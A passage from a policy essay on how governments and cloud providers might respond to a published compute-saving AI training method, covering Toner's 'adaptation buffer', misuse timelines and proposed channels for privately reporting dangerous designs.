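The rule does not cover a customer in Texas or Germany. Cloud companies could use their contracts to ask such a customer about a large training run, or refuse to host it. They can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but they cannot easily tell which training method the customer uses. Trump's June order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or publishing them.

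The EU AI Office has firmer powers once a model is on the European market. It can demand information from the developer, test the model, and classify it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. This would help with a method like Tern's, but the Office could act only after somebody had identified the model.

Chips are a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium because better methods keep reducing the number a developer needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. For the first months after Tern's post, controlling chips may still be the best way to slow groups that don't own large clusters.

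### Using the time before misuse

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepted that advanced AI could help terrorists and hackers, but argued against trying to permanently prevent such abilities from spreading. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Controls on a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover ever smaller groups of chips, becoming more intrusive and less effective each year.

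Toner suggests treating the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of similar models as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, Toner's examples include training operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools into widely used software and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, they include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had also called for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to change or restrict what AI can do.

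A method like Tern's shortens the buffer. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and that misuse becomes likely once 10²⁴ is enough. If ordinary progress cuts the required compute threefold each year, the buffer lasts 4.2 years. An additional 5.5-fold saving shortens it to 2.6 years, and a fifty-fold saving shortens it to less than eight months. With the fifty-fold saving, misuse could become likely by late August 2027, before the American policy on screening DNA orders takes full effect in October 2027.

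Commey's assumption that each side's waiting time is random, with a constant rate, gives a rough idea of the consequences. If attackers wait B years on average and defenders need D years, the chance that defenders finish first is

B / (B + D)

If defenders need a year on average, their chance is 81 per cent without Tern's method, 73 per cent with a 5.5-fold saving and 39 per cent with a fifty-fold saving. Halving the time they need would raise the last figure to 56 per cent.

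These figures assume that attackers have to train a model themselves, but they may download one instead, since open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best models. In that case, open releases could end the buffer before anybody completes a run with Tern's method. Defenders would need to hurry even if Tern were wrong, and the post would be one more reason to do work they should already have started.

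American officials have some authority to act. Trump's June order told CISA to help state and local bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. It also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That is enough time to look for urgent flaws, but not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals.

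Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is a limited delay in the spread of the ability, such as keeping the newest models private for some months. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier. A quiet test of Tern's method would help with the forecasting, because defenders could plan for a specific range of dates.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, and mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A post-training recipe could do that. Toner also limits the argument to misuse. If the largest developers use Tern's method to build systems that nobody can control, stockpiles and software patches are unlikely to help much.

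### Where can a private person report a design?

A reader who noticed Tern's post on Monday and wanted to tell someone in authority would have trouble finding the right place. AI companies accept reports about flaws in their own products. CISA's new portal, VINCE-NT, went live on 17 September 2026. It is for flaws that may receive a CVE number, the standard label for a software flaw, according to the agency's statement quoted in SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The EU AI Office has a confidential tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, but Tern hasn't breached the Act by posting a method.

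NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing, and mentions no way for private individuals to report dangerous research. The UK AI Security Institute also does not appear to have a dedicated channel for such reports. Anyone can email either body, but a stranger has no assurance that somebody will read the message, keep it confidential or reply.

Researchers have made more progress on reporting flaws in AI systems. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-workers proposed a standard report form with rules for acting in good faith, legal protection for people who follow the rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to share reports of flaws with every company affected (summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). The group expected many flaws to affect several companies, because developers use similar data and architectures.

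The first proposal has since led to a working prototype. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Their prototype requires six answers, shows further questions only where relevant, and produces one report for several recipients.

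*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the flaw-reporting system on 1 July 2026. At that point the system was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

FLARE-AI accepts "hazards", which it defines as conditions that may lead to an incident. Someone could probably stretch that definition to cover Tern's method. But the form is for reporting problems with AI systems to companies that can fix their products. None of those companies can fix a training method, and sending the report to all of them would bring Tern's post to the attention of the developers best able to use the method.

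The 2025 proposals would need changes to work for designs. A useful form would have fields for the size of the author's tests, what is already public, how many people have the design, and whether anyone has contacted the author. Legal protection would have to cover authors who report their own discoveries as well as people who test company products. The coordination center is the hardest part to copy, because its creators imagined a partly public record of known flaws and repairs, and a public record of dangerous training methods would direct readers to the most effective ones.

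### Should a channel exist before it is needed?

The best argument for preparing a channel is that authors could use it before they publish. Tern might have had doubts on Sunday and written to a body known to answer quickly and give credit. The draft treaty on superintelligence includes a secure channel for accidental discoveries, but a much smaller service could start without a treaty. Institutions that wait for a real case would have to hire testers, rent chips and agree on confidentiality rules in the week the design spreads.

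Critics can reasonably expect a flood of worthless reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies worried about liability may report too much, and cites the overloaded American system for reporting child abuse images. AI tools would make the problem worse, because people can use them to write convincing papers about methods that don't work.

The cost of sorting the reports may be manageable. Suppose the channel receives 1,000 reports a year and a quick reading leaves 108, as in the earlier example of false alarms. A test run of 10²¹ FLOP for each would cost about $184,000 in total, and the tester could reuse the same standard runs for comparison. If ten methods then deserved the larger test of 10²³ FLOP, that would add another $1.7 million. Even with salaries, the total would be small compared with the cost of developing one frontier model. The greater danger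 is that staff get used to false alarms and dismiss an important report.

Theft is a more serious objection. A body that collects unpublished designs would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services and competing companies. Even if it handled only public posts, its test results would show which ones were worth copying. When the White House opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

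The channel could reduce this risk by storing very little. FLARE-AI already lets people write a report and download it without leaving a copy on the system. An author with an unpublished design could first send a summary of its claimed effect and a hash of the full text. If the claim seemed important, the author could bring the code to an isolated cluster, and the staff could erase it after the test. The staff would still remember the main idea, so only a few people should see the design.

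Who hosts a reporting system also matters. Until September 2026, Carnegie Mellon University hosted the system for reporting software flaws to CISA. CISA now hosts the replacement itself, which may be more convenient for officials, but an author who distrusts the government might prefer to approach a university.

On balance, opening a small channel seems better than waiting. It could begin by taking tips about public posts and publish only how many it had checked. It would then hold little secret information beyond its test results. It should accept unpublished designs only after independent security specialists have tried to break in and failed.
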